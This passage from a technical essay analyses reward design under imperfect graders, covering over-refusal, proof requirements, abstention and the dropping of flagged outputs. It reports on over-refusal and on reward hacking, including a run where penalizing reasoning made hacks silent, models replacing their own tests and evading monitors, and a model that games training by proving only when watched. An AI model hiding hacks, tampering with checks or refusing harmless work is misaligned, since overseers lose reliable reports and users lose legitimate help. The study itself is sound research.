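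### Drawing the boundary

The grader can often tell what a patch is about even when it can't see the flaw. Suppose 30 of the 100 patches change encryption or login code, and eight of the ten flaws are in those 30. Ten of the 30 mention encryption in their titles, and four of those ten are flawed.

| Patches penalized | Good patches left | Flawed patches left | Value of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
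| None | 90 | 10 | −110 |
| The 10 with encryption in the title | 84 | 6 | −36 |
| The 30 that touch encryption or login code | 68 | 2 | +28 |
| All 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The narrow boundary leaves too many flaws unpenalized, and the widest one penalizes too much good work. A group is worth penalizing when its share of bad outputs is above the break-even share of 4.8%. That share is 27% among the 30 patches and 2.9% among the other 70, so only the 30 are worth penalizing. Someone has to estimate these shares, but that is easier than finding the individual flaws.

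A boundary based on format is easier to apply but easier to get around. A trainer can use a trivial program to penalize every patch longer than 500 lines, but the policy can then split a long patch into several short ones with the same flaw.

The trainer can also penalize outputs for which no adequate check exists, for example code in a language that the security scanner doesn't support. This defines the penalized class by the reason the grader is unsure, and the class shrinks whenever someone builds a new check. However, if a scanner that catches only half of all flaws counts as adequate, many patches would escape the penalty even though they may still have flaws.

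### Over-refusal

Language models that refuse dangerous requests provide the best evidence of the drawbacks of penalizing every unclear output. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes over-refusal as the rejection of harmless prompts that superficially resemble harmful ones, such as "How to kill a python process", which asks how to stop a program. Strengthening a model's safety training so that it rejects more harmful prompts can also lead it to reject more of these harmless ones.

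Tests that use only ordinary questions can completely miss an increase in refusals of harmless prompts that look unsafe. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) measured two defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. With either defense, the model refused fewer than 1% of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that look unsafe, the defenses raised refusals by 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points, from a starting rate of about 12%.

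The older over-refusal tests have also become less informative. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that results for six models on the classic test sets are close to saturated. Over-refusal is easier to see in specialist work. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 protein-design prompts, arranged in 47 sets of three. The prompts in each set describe the same task but name different target proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a dangerous pathogen, and one that is either a toxin or from an organism under the strictest controls. In May 2026, the models' overall refusal rates on these prompts ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

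Weidener and colleagues argue that the refusal rate is a poor measure of safety. They use Youden's J, which is the rate of correct refusals minus the rate of mistaken ones. A model that refuses everything scores 0, as does a model that refuses nothing. Grok 4.20 had the best score, 0.787, but ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the highest-risk prompts.

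Of the strict refusals from Anthropic's models, 99.8% carried the same reason code, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of a few standard refusal templates rather than case-by-case reasoning. They attribute the pattern more to how users access the models than to the models' weights. The study therefore measures the drawbacks of a wide boundary, wherever the developer applies it, and cannot isolate the effect of a training penalty. The categories also depend on the target protein, but a researcher who wants to bind a toxin may be trying to neutralize it.

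Refusals do more damage when a task has many steps, because a single refusal can stop the whole task. If a model has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing each step of a five-step task, it completes only 59% of legitimate tasks.

One remedy is to add a reward that counteracts the penalty. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) scores answers to harmless prompts by averaging two grades, one for helpfulness and one for not refusing. This works when the developer knows which prompts are harmless. Using it for patches would require tasks on which the trainer can confirm that the policy's work is good, and an unclear class doesn't provide them.

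### When the penalty moves the problem out of sight

A policy can also avoid a penalty by removing the visible sign and keeping the behavior. Return to the 30 patches that touch encryption or login code, and suppose the grader recognizes them by their file names and comments. The policy might learn to write some of them without these signs. If a fraction d of the 30 comes back in disguise, with the same share of flaws, the accepted patches are worth

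28 + 22d − 160d = 28 − 138d.

When d is above about 20%, the accepted patches do more harm than good. At d = 100%, the value is −110 again, and the trainer can also no longer see the signs that used to mark the riskiest patches.

Google reported a real case of this in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to a model's written reasoning. The details come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Over the course of training:

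- The frequency of words associated with reward hacking fell by 61%.
- Features of the solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common.
- The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the features in the second item track the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to 46. Anyone monitoring the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen what looked like a large improvement while the behavior got worse.

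In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning hacks, although it is only one comparison. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the increase in hacking, which can also grow simply because hacks earn reward.

The penalty in this case fell on behavior that the grader could recognize, whereas a class penalty also falls on good outputs. Training then rewards even an honest policy for staying out of the penalized class, so good and flawed patches may both lose the comments that triggered the penalty. If the penalty is for missing evidence, the policy can instead learn to add needless displays of diligence, a form of overjustification. It is safest to define the class by signs that the policy can't remove without also removing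 the danger.

### Why skepticism can bring out proof

The strongest argument for penalizing unclear outputs comes from economics. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered sellers who can prove the quality of their goods but don't have to. They concluded that if buyers are skeptical of anything unproven, good sellers will choose to prove their quality.

Suppose five sellers have goods worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and each can prove the value for free. Buyers at first pay the average, 3, for an unproven good. The sellers with goods worth 5 and 4 do better by proving it. The remaining goods are worth 2 on average, so buyers now pay only 2 for an unproven good, and the seller whose good is worth 3 also proves it. The average falls to 1.5, and the seller whose good is worth 2 does the same. Only the good worth 1 remains unproven, so buyers now know that a seller who offers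 no proof has the worst good.

The process can stop early if proof is expensive. At a cost of 1.2, the seller with the best good still gains by proving its value (3.8 against 3). The remaining goods then average 2.5, so the next seller also gains (2.8 against 2.5). But the third seller would keep only 1.8 after paying for proof and can get 2 by staying silent, so the three worst goods remain unproven.

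In the running example, suppose the policy can attach a proof to any good patch but to no flawed one, and that doing so subtracts 0.3 from what the patch earns. Unproven patches earn 0. Each proven patch earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, so the policy proves all 90 good patches, and the batch is worth 63. If a proof subtracted more than 1, a proven patch would earn less than 0, so the policy would prove nothing and the batch would be worth 0.

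If the trainer still gave unproven patches +1, adding a proof would only reduce the reward, and the policy would go back to writing unproven patches worth −110 per batch. A penalty for unproven work can therefore be much better than its immediate effect suggests, because it discards good patches only until the policy learns to prove them.

Requiring proof still isn't always worthwhile. It beats accepting everything when the proofs cost less than the flaws they exclude:

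(1 − q) · c < q · h,

where c is the cost of a proof and h the damage from a flaw. With c = 0.3 and h = 20, the bad share must be above about 1.5%. If only one patch in 100 is flawed, accepting the whole batch is worth 79, while requiring proofs leaves 99 · 0.7 = 69.3.

The argument also depends on the reward subtracting the value of the resources used for each proof. Many training setups don't penalize longer outputs or more computing. Without this penalty, the policy would prove every good patch even if each proof used resources worth 1.5, and the batch would be worth −45, which is worse than discarding it.

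A policy also doesn't reason like a seller unless training has made it do so. AISI's *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, another research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists Milgrom's work among the ideas that could help predict what strategic AI models will reveal. It notes that, unlike in most of economics, training can change the sender's goals in response to its earlier actions. A model that can tell it is in training could supply proofs to avoid being changed, then stop when nobody requires them.

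The argument therefore works only if good outputs can be proven good with acceptable effort and harmful ones cannot. Research on training models to write checkable answers tests both conditions.

### Training models to write checkable answers

In 2024, researchers at OpenAI tried to make a strong model's mathematics easier for a weaker one to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, used grade-school problems with known answers. The "prover" writes solutions, and a much smaller "verifier" scores how convincing they are. They define checkability by two properties:

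- Completeness: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- Soundness: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution from any prover of the same kind.

These correspond to the two conditions above. Neural networks can meet them only approximately, so training alternates between two steps:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier provers.
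2. The prover learns two roles. In the "helpful" role it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect ones that do.

The most effective reward that Kirchner and colleagues tested contains a class penalty. A solution with a below-average verifier score gets −1, whether or not it is correct. Above the average, a helpful solution earns its score if it is correct and loses that amount if it isn't. An alternative reward that put correctness first led to worse training. They suspect that the two roles developed different styles, which let the verifier separate them without learning to check the mathematics.

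For comparison, they trained another prover only for correctness. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer and eventually almost unintelligible. Contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging them. The helpful prover's solutions were about as easy to check as the initial model's and much more accurate, though less accurate than those of the prover trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that it might shrink if one model solved the problem freely and another turned the solution into a readable justification.

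Soundness also improved, with sneaky provers needing more training to fool later verifiers. After the first round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute resisted all three types of attack for as long as the attacks ran. But the remaining sneaky solutions had subtler errors, and people caught fewer of them in later rounds, although that result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute made training unstable, and one as large as the prover did not become more robust.

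These results support the disclosure argument in a favorable setting. The reward always included the correct answer, so the trainer could already tell good outputs from bad ones. Without that information, the trainer can reward only how convincing a solution is. When Kirchner and colleagues tried this, verifiers became somewhat harder to fool, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions.

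### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal verification is much closer to the sellers' proofs. A proof checker is a small program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step is valid. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if a language model writes nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. A trainer can therefore reward an accepted proof without understanding it.

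A penalty for unproven code used to be impractical for most software because proofs took too much work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) notes that formal verification has historically taken years of expert effort. In the project it describes, carried out with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The proofs are long, at about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report. Anthropic also reports that in another project Claude took 11 days to write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Proofs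 are taking less effort to produce, which makes a penalty for unproven code easier to justify.

An accepted proof still covers only the property it states. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the library proofs guarantee that each of 239 test programs exits normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. This guarantee holds within a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

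Many security flaws never cause a crash. For example, a program can show one customer another customer's invoices and still run normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such errors logic bugs, which are violations of the implicit rules for how the software should work. These bugs rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

Suppose four of the ten flaws in the running example are logic bugs and the other six cause memory errors. If the trainer requires a no-crash proof that reduces each patch's value by 0.3, the 90 good patches and the four with logic bugs can all get one. The batch is then worth 63 − 4 · 20.3 = −18.2. This is much better than −110 but worse than discarding everything, and the four flawed patches come with a proof that may reassure their users. With three logic bugs instead of four, the batch would be worth +2.1.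 Training could also make logic bugs more common, as with any accepted error.

The remedy is to require proof of the right property, but someone has to specify it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work at a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes specifying and modeling what the software should do. In *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. If the policy writes the specification, it can choose one that is easy to satisfy and doesn't cover the danger. The library project avoided this by deriving its specifications from existing tests.

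Nobody can formally prove that a research proposal is worth pursuing or that a medical summary emphasizes the right risks. For work like this, penalizing unproven outputs only discourages the whole class. The effect is mixed when only some good outputs can be proven. If 30 of the 90 good patches can get an adequate proof, the batch is worth 21 instead of 63, and training shifts the policy toward the kinds of patches it can prove. This shift is an improvement if the same task has a provable solution, but otherwise the policy learns to leave the task undone.

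## What happens if the grader gives no verdict on outputs it cannot judge?

When a grader cannot judge an output, the trainer can leave that output out of the update, so that training neither rewards nor penalizes it directly. This wastes less good work than penalizing every output the grader cannot judge, and in one set of experiments it also interfered slightly less with learning. But it prevented reward hacking less reliably than penalties did, and it does nothing about flawed outputs that the grader confidently approves.

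### When a classifier should abstain

Selective prediction is the study of classifiers that may answer "don't know". The standard rule for when they should do so comes from a 1970 paper by Chow. In the notation of Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, a classifier should abstain on an input x when

r(x) > ε,

where r(x) is the expected loss from its best available answer and ε is the cost of abstaining.

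In the running example, approving a good patch is worth +1, approving a flawed patch is worth −20, and discarding any patch is worth 0. The grader should therefore abstain when the chance of a flaw is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. If it gives every patch a 10% chance of being flawed, it abstains on the whole batch. If it has evidence that flaws are concentrated in the 30 patches that touch encryption or login code, it abstains on those and approves the other 70, for a total of +28.

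Such a grader has a coverage, which is the share of cases it answers, and a selective risk, which is its average loss on those cases and often just its error rate. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) study the trade-off between the two in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*. Here, reducing coverage from 100% to 70% reduces the error rate from 10% to 2.9%. A trainer who cannot assign a loss to abstaining can instead set a maximum error rate and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize the error rate. Franc and colleagues prove that all three versions lead to the same kind of rule, which is to answer whenever the expected loss is below some threshold.

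Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, showed how well this can work for image recognition. They ranked images by the highest probability a network gave to any label, then used labeled images to choose a confidence cutoff for each target error rate. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. When the network always answered, it was wrong about 6.5% of the time on this set.

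| Target error rate | Error rate on test images | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 78.6% |
| 2% | 1.5% | 84.7% |
| 5% | 4.9% | 96.0% |

The guarantee for each target holds with 99.9% probability if the labels are right and new images come from the same source as the old ones. Reward training can violate both conditions, because the labels may come from a grader with a blind spot and the policy's outputs change with every update.

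El-Yaniv and Wiener also study what it takes to make no errors. Their strategy keeps every candidate rule that fits the labeled examples and answers only where all the rules give the same answer. If there are finitely many candidate rules, the share of abstentions shrinks toward zero as examples accumulate. For linear classifiers, which form an infinite family, they construct a case in which any method that guarantees zero errors must abstain on everything. An unclear class has a similar effect, because "all these patches are sound" and "all these patches are flawed" both fit what the grader can see. If the trainer treats the grader's approvals as correct labels, every remaining rule may classify the flawed patches as good.

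### What "no verdict" means in an update

In selective prediction, abstaining keeps a doubtful case out of use, but dropping a patch from a training update still leaves the policy free to write more like it. If the trainer drops the 30 risky patches and the policy keeps writing such patches at the same rate and with the same flaws, users who accept the whole next batch still lose 110 points. To get the +28, someone also has to hold back those patches after training.

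The trainer also has to turn "no verdict" into an instruction for the optimizer, and some obvious choices are not neutral. Suppose GRPO samples eight patches, of which the grader accepts four (reward 1), rejects two (reward 0) and cannot judge two. If the two unclear patches score 0, the group mean is 0.5, so they fall 0.5 below it and training discourages them as strongly as the rejected ones. The mean of the other six rewards is 0.667. Giving the unclear patches that score, or dropping them, produces no direct push. After division by the standard deviation, the advantages are:

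| Treatment of the two unclear patches | Accepted | Rejected | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 1 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.58 |
| Score 0 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Score 0.5 | +0.90 | −1.51 | −0.30 |
| Score 0.667 | +0.82 | −1.63 | 0 |
| Drop | +0.71 | −1.41 | none |

The half mark acts as a small penalty here because most of the judged patches passed. On a harder problem with one accepted patch, five rejected and two unclear, the half mark gives the unclear patches an advantage of +0.71. A fixed "neutral" score therefore trains the policy to write unclear patches on the problems where it usually fails.

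The last two rows differ because patches scored at the mean still count in the standard deviation, making it smaller and raising the other advantages by about 15%. Under either choice, the probability of an unclear patch can still change, because the policy uses the same parameters for all its outputs. If unclear patches resemble accepted ones more than rejected ones, training can make them more common.

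### When too little is left to compare

Dropping unclear patches can also leave a group with no training signal. If all the remaining patches pass, every advantage is zero. Suppose each patch independently has a 50% chance of being accepted, 25% of being rejected and 25% of being unclear. In groups of eight, about 0.8% of groups give no signal if unclear patches score 0 like rejected ones, compared with about 10% if the trainer drops them.

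Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) faced a severe version of this problem in *JURY-RL*, which trains models on mathematics without known answers. The method takes the most common answer in each group of solutions and tries to prove it in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. If the proof succeeds, every solution with that answer earns 1 and the others earn 0. If the proof fails, giving the whole group zero would stop learning, while rewarding the most common answer could reinforce a shared mistake.

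They chose a third option, which lowers the reward for the most common but unproven answer and divides a compensating reward among the other answers according to how often each occurs. Suppose five solutions reach answer A, two reach B and one reaches C. With the penalty constant set to 1 for illustration, each A solution gets −0.23, each B solution gets +0.49 and the C solution gets +0.18. The rewards for all eight solutions add up to zero, apart from rounding. Models trained this way did about as well on their first attempt as models trained with known answers, and their solutions were more varied.

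However, this still gives a verdict on unclear outputs, even though the total is zero. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, a proof attempt can fail because the answer is wrong or because the software could not formalize or prove it. If A is correct but hard to prove, the update pushes the policy toward B and C. That risk seems acceptable in mathematics, where a later proof can correct the mistake. For security patches, the same update would reward unusual code that nobody has checked.

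### Dropping compared with penalties

The best direct comparison comes from Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, on programming problems, and left a loophole that let the model's code replace the function that tested it. A response counted as a hack if it passed its own tests but failed the real ones. During training, a monitor flagged suspected hacks, and the trainer either subtracted a penalty from their reward or dropped the flagged responses.

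The three researchers had published a preliminary version in December 2025. It used three runs per method, each with a different random seed. Without intervention, the model's hacking rate rose from about 0.1% to 79%. When the monitor used perfect labels, penalties kept hacking near zero and dropping kept it at 0.9%. Across all levels of monitor accuracy, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with dropping but in only one with penalties.

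Dropping harmed learning less, though. At equal monitor accuracy, models trained with dropping scored 2.3 percentage points higher on programming problems than those trained with penalties (95% interval 0.3 to 4.3). This makes sense because a good solution that the monitor wrongly flags only loses its reward under dropping, while a penalty teaches the policy to avoid it. Heavy dropping can still be dangerous. In one of the failed runs, once the monitor was flagging more than half of the responses, the remaining batch was so small that the few hacks the monitor missed had much more influence.

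The 2026 study ran each method with ten seeds for 400 steps, with 16 responses to each of 16 problems per step. Wong and colleagues counted a run as failed if hacks came to outnumber correct responses, or if correctness fell below half its starting level. Every run without a monitor failed. The two realistic kinds of monitor they tested were a probe, which is a small classifier applied to the model's internal activations, and a larger language model used as a judge. With either monitor and an ordinary penalty, most runs still failed.

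The model learned to evade some of these monitors. Larger or more frequent penalties generally suppressed hacking better, but with the probe they also strengthened the incentive to adapt to the monitor. The largest penalties were scaled to the probe's score, and 40% of runs with them ended with the model giving useless answers that avoided the penalty. Dropping outputs completely prevented one worrying form of adaptation to the probe, although hacking still emerged in some of those runs. Dropping outputs had no benefit with the judge.

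Two other tasks gave mixed results. In a medical chat task, the loophole rewarded the model for agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Wong and colleagues combined dropping with easier questions and a more sensitive probe. This reduced hacking by 22.4 percentage points, to the level of training without the loophole, and lowered performance by only 1.2 points. At that sensitivity, the probe flagged 75% of the hacks in a held-out set but also 48% of the other responses. In a task that rewarded detailed biographies, the same approach reduced invented facts by only 9 points, and the result was slightly worse with dropping than it would have been with a penalty.

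### Why hacking survived the removal of every hack

Wong and colleagues also ran the programming task with perfect labels and dropped every true hack, but hacking still occurred in four of ten runs. This happened because their definition of a hack excluded responses that replaced the tests but also solved the problem. Those responses stayed in the batch and earned full reward, so training kept reinforcing the habit of replacing the tests. Because the trainer dropped the hacks without penalizing them, the model didn't learn that they were undesirable.

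Dropping by outcome can create this pressure even if tampering with the tests doesn't help solve the problem. Suppose the policy writes 1,000 responses, tampers in 100 of them, and solves 20% of problems whether or not it tampers.

| | Solved (kept, rewarded) | Failed and kept | Failed and dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| With tampering | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| Without tampering | 180 | 720 | 0 |

Every tampering response left in the batch earns a reward, compared with only 20% of the other responses, so training reinforces tampering. As tampering becomes more common, so do hacks, which the trainer drops without discouraging them. If the 80 hacks had stayed in the batch with a reward of 0, 20% of tampering responses would have earned a reward, the same share as other responses, and training would not have favored tampering. In the real runs, some tampering responses failed even their own tests and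 stayed in the batch with a low reward, which would have weakened the effect.

The same thing could happen with unclear patches. Suppose a reviewer approves encryption patches that are easy to check and gives no verdict on the rest. Every encryption patch left in the batch then earns 1, and the policy learns to change encryption code more often. To avoid this, the trainer can drop all patches on a topic, including those the reviewer would have approved.

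Dropping outputs also never directly discourages flawed ones. If the grader has doubts about nine of the ten flawed patches and drops them, the tenth still earns 1. Flawed patches as a group are then still reinforced, though only a tenth as much as before. Their share of outputs may still fall, because good patches keep their full reinforcement. If the nine doubtful patches scored −1 instead, the average reward for a flawed patch would be −0.8, and training would discourage flawed patches.

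### Random errors and learnable errors

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Wong and colleagues built artificial monitors by randomly flipping some of the perfect labels, so that 90%, 70% or 50% were right, and used these monitors to apply penalties. The 90% and 70% versions prevented hacking and preserved learning at least as well as real monitors of the same or higher accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn, while a real monitor's mistakes depend on features that the policy can change.

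The expected rewards explain much of the 90% result. A solution that compiles earns 0.5, passing the tests adds 3, and a flag subtracts 3. With a 90% accurate monitor, a hack earns

0.9 · 0.5 + 0.1 · 3.5 = 0.8

on average. An honest attempt that succeeds 35% of the time, with a 10% chance of a mistaken flag, earns

0.5 + 0.35 · 3 − 0.1 · 3 = 1.25,

so honest attempts pay better. By the same arithmetic, the two are equal at an accuracy of 82.5%. At 70%, hacking would earn 1.4 and an honest attempt 0.65. A 70% accurate monitor should therefore fail to deter hacking at that success rate, and its good showing partly reflects how badly the real monitors did.

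Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, found the same pattern in a survey of 58 studies of grader errors. If a grader wrongly accepts bad outputs at rate ρ⁺ and wrongly rejects good ones at rate ρ⁻, a good output's average reward exceeds a bad one's by

J = (1 − ρ⁻) − ρ⁺.

When both rates are 10%, J is 0.8, so training is slower but still favors good outputs. The survey covers an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark even though the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed. With correct rewards, it reached 75.9%. However, a Llama model collapsed when only 30% were reversed.

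Errors that a policy can learn to trigger are much more harmful. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the checker wrongly accepted any answer with a particular, easily produced feature. Accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. The policy did not exploit a similar error that occurred only half the time.

A grader that abstains well at the start of training may abstain badly later if the policy can learn which outputs it fails to flag. In three of the runs with a judge, the judge's accuracy fell by 43% during training. Three other judges that the policy had never trained against also became 30% to 34% less accurate on its responses. A trainer who relies on abstention therefore has to keep testing it on the policy's current outputs.

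### Does the grader know where it is blind?

Abstention helps only if the grader withholds verdicts mainly on flawed outputs. Suppose it can withhold ten verdicts on the 100 patches. The remaining patches are worth +90 if it picks the ten flawed ones, but about −99 if it picks at random, which leaves about 81 good patches and nine flawed ones. Withholding verdicts on four good patches and six flawed ones leaves 86 − 80 = +6, while withholding five of each leaves 85 − 100 = −15. The grader must therefore withhold verdicts on at least six of the ten flawed patches for the rest to be worth using.

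Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, analyze why real classifiers fall short of this ideal. Part of the gap comes from cases that nobody could predict from the available information, and a perfectly unclear class consists entirely of such cases. Other causes are weak models, small samples, changes in the data and confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order.

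Correcting a grader's overconfidence does little to change how it ranks outputs. Under Chow's rule, the correction can change the decision about the whole batch, but it can't separate the ten flawed patches from the rest, and neither can a better estimate of the bad share. Rabanser and Papernot found that methods that produce a new ranking help more, such as combining several different models, whose disagreement can signal doubt.

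*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule also stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of cases. A trainer who knows that reviewers are too confident about encryption code could require more certainty for that code. But the trainer first has to learn of their overconfidence, for example from past security incidents or a better judge's verdicts on a sample.

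People are not reliably better at knowing when to abstain. In the *TASTE* study of research proposals, strong confidence was a useful sign of accuracy only after researchers had discussed their judgments with a colleague. A reviewer working alone and quickly may therefore abstain on the wrong patches. Abstention is most dependable when people know in advance what the grader cannot check, such as a library the reviewer cannot open or a programming language the security scanner doesn't support.

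### When the hardest tasks are left out

Even when a grader withholds verdicts only where it should, this can distort what the policy learns, because graders tend to be least certain about the hardest work. Suppose half of the outputs come from easy tasks and half from hard ones, and the grader can judge 90% of the easy outputs but only 20% of the hard ones. Coverage is 55%, and hard tasks supply only 18% of the outputs used in training. The policy then trains mostly on easy work, and its behavior on hard tasks depends largely on how well that training generalizes. The measured error rate can also look very low, because it leaves out the outputs most likely to be wrong. Reporting coverage separately for each level of difficulty would reveal the problem.

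Forcing a verdict on hard tasks can be worse than giving none. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a checker without reference answers wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. Training on those verdicts would teach the policy to abandon many of its correct solutions to hard problems. The evidence is mixed for responses that hit the length limit before giving a final answer. Leaving them out of the update helps if the limit is short but not if it is long.

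Fewer hard problems can also make training safer. When Wong and colleagues replaced some of their hard programming problems with easier ones, the share of runs without a monitor that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%. Models trained on the easiest set also scored about four percentage points higher on the same hard test problems, probably because training could reinforce more honest solutions before the models discovered the loophole. But Wong and colleagues kept the number of training problems the same, whereas a trainer who drops hard tasks without adding easier ones has fewer examples left.

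## Should the model be rewarded for declining to answer?

A trainer can reward the policy for declining tasks it would probably get wrong, instead of having the grader withhold its verdict. This can sharply reduce errors if the grader catches them. When the grader misses an error, the policy still earns more reward for answering than for declining. Even with a perfect grader, training can turn a capable model into one that declines almost everything.

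### Three rewards instead of two

Training with an answer key usually pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess never earns less than "I don't know". The common remedy pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. If the policy has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

p − λ(1 − p) = (1 + λ)p − λ,

which is positive when p > λ/(1 + λ). This is Chow's rule again, applied to the model instead of the grader. A penalty of 1 makes answering worthwhile above 50%, a penalty of 3 above 75%, and a penalty of 9 above 90%. In the running example, a penalty of 20 gives a threshold of 95.2%, which matches the break-even bad share of 4.8%.

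GRPO applies this threshold to the policy's own success rate. Suppose a group contains n_c correct answers and n_w wrong ones, and the policy declined the rest of the time. Declining earns more than the group's average exactly when λ · n_w > n_c, or equivalently when the share of correct answers among the attempts is below λ/(1 + λ). At λ = 1, GRPO reinforces declining in a group with two correct answers and four wrong ones, and discourages it if those counts are reversed.

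*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating such a threshold in a test's instructions. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) found that instructions alone did little. The researchers told 11 leading models of the time about penalties of up to 100 for a wrong answer, but the models typically still declined fewer than 1% of questions.

### What the reward does in practice

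Training with the three-way reward has a much larger effect. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, used it with λ = 1 to train Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and gave the model retrieved documents to consult. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, while correct ones rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. A version that treated declining as harshly as a wrong answer got 60.3% right and 39.5% wrong, and almost never declined. They also varied the reward for declining:

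| Reward for declining | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

In another variant, the trainer first identified questions that the model got wrong in all 256 attempts, then gave a reward of +1 for declining those. This did slightly worse than the plain reward. Wei and colleagues attribute the result to labels that went out of date as the model changed.

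Larger penalties reduce errors further but make the model decline more. Mohamadi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on the harder problems of the mathematics benchmark MATH. Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems. It was right on 95.8% of the problems it answered. A declined problem can go to a less cautious model. Asking five models in order, from the most to the least cautious, until one answered gave 90.0% correct answers with an average of 1.58 queries per problem, compared with 91.05% for a majority vote over 16 answers.

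The reward for declining can also adapt to each question. *TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 1 − 2p̂, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among a group's attempts. Since answering earns 2p̂ − 1 on average, this leaves the threshold at 50% but doubles the difference between declining and answering. Using it directly as a reward raises the group mean on hard questions, which weakens the signal from the few correct answers. *TIAR* therefore adds it to the advantage of the declined outputs after normalization. In a single training run, this beat the fixed reward on only 17 of 31 datasets, on a measure that penalizes both missed and needless refusals.

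A reward for declining has no effect if the policy never declines during training. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave Granite-3.3-2B open-ended mathematics problems. The model initially declined 0.03% of them, and after training with a reward of −0.25 for declining, it declined none. When they first trained it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know", it later declined 39% of the problems. Wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, but correct ones also fell, from 46% to 35%.

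### When the grader misses errors

The threshold above assumes that the grader recognizes every wrong answer. Suppose it catches a wrong answer with probability d and otherwise pays +1. A wrong answer then earns (1 − d) − dλ = 1 − d(1 + λ) on average, so answering earns

p + (1 − p) · [1 − d(1 + λ)] = 1 − (1 − p)d(1 + λ).

This is positive when p > 1 − 1/(d(1 + λ)). If d(1 + λ) is below 1, answering always pays, even for a policy that is certain to be wrong. At λ = 3:

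| Share of errors caught (d) | The policy should answer | Penalty that would restore the 75% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 75% | 3 |
| 0.5 | above 50% | 7 |
| 0.25 | always | 15 |
| 0.1 | always | 39 |
| 0 | always | none |

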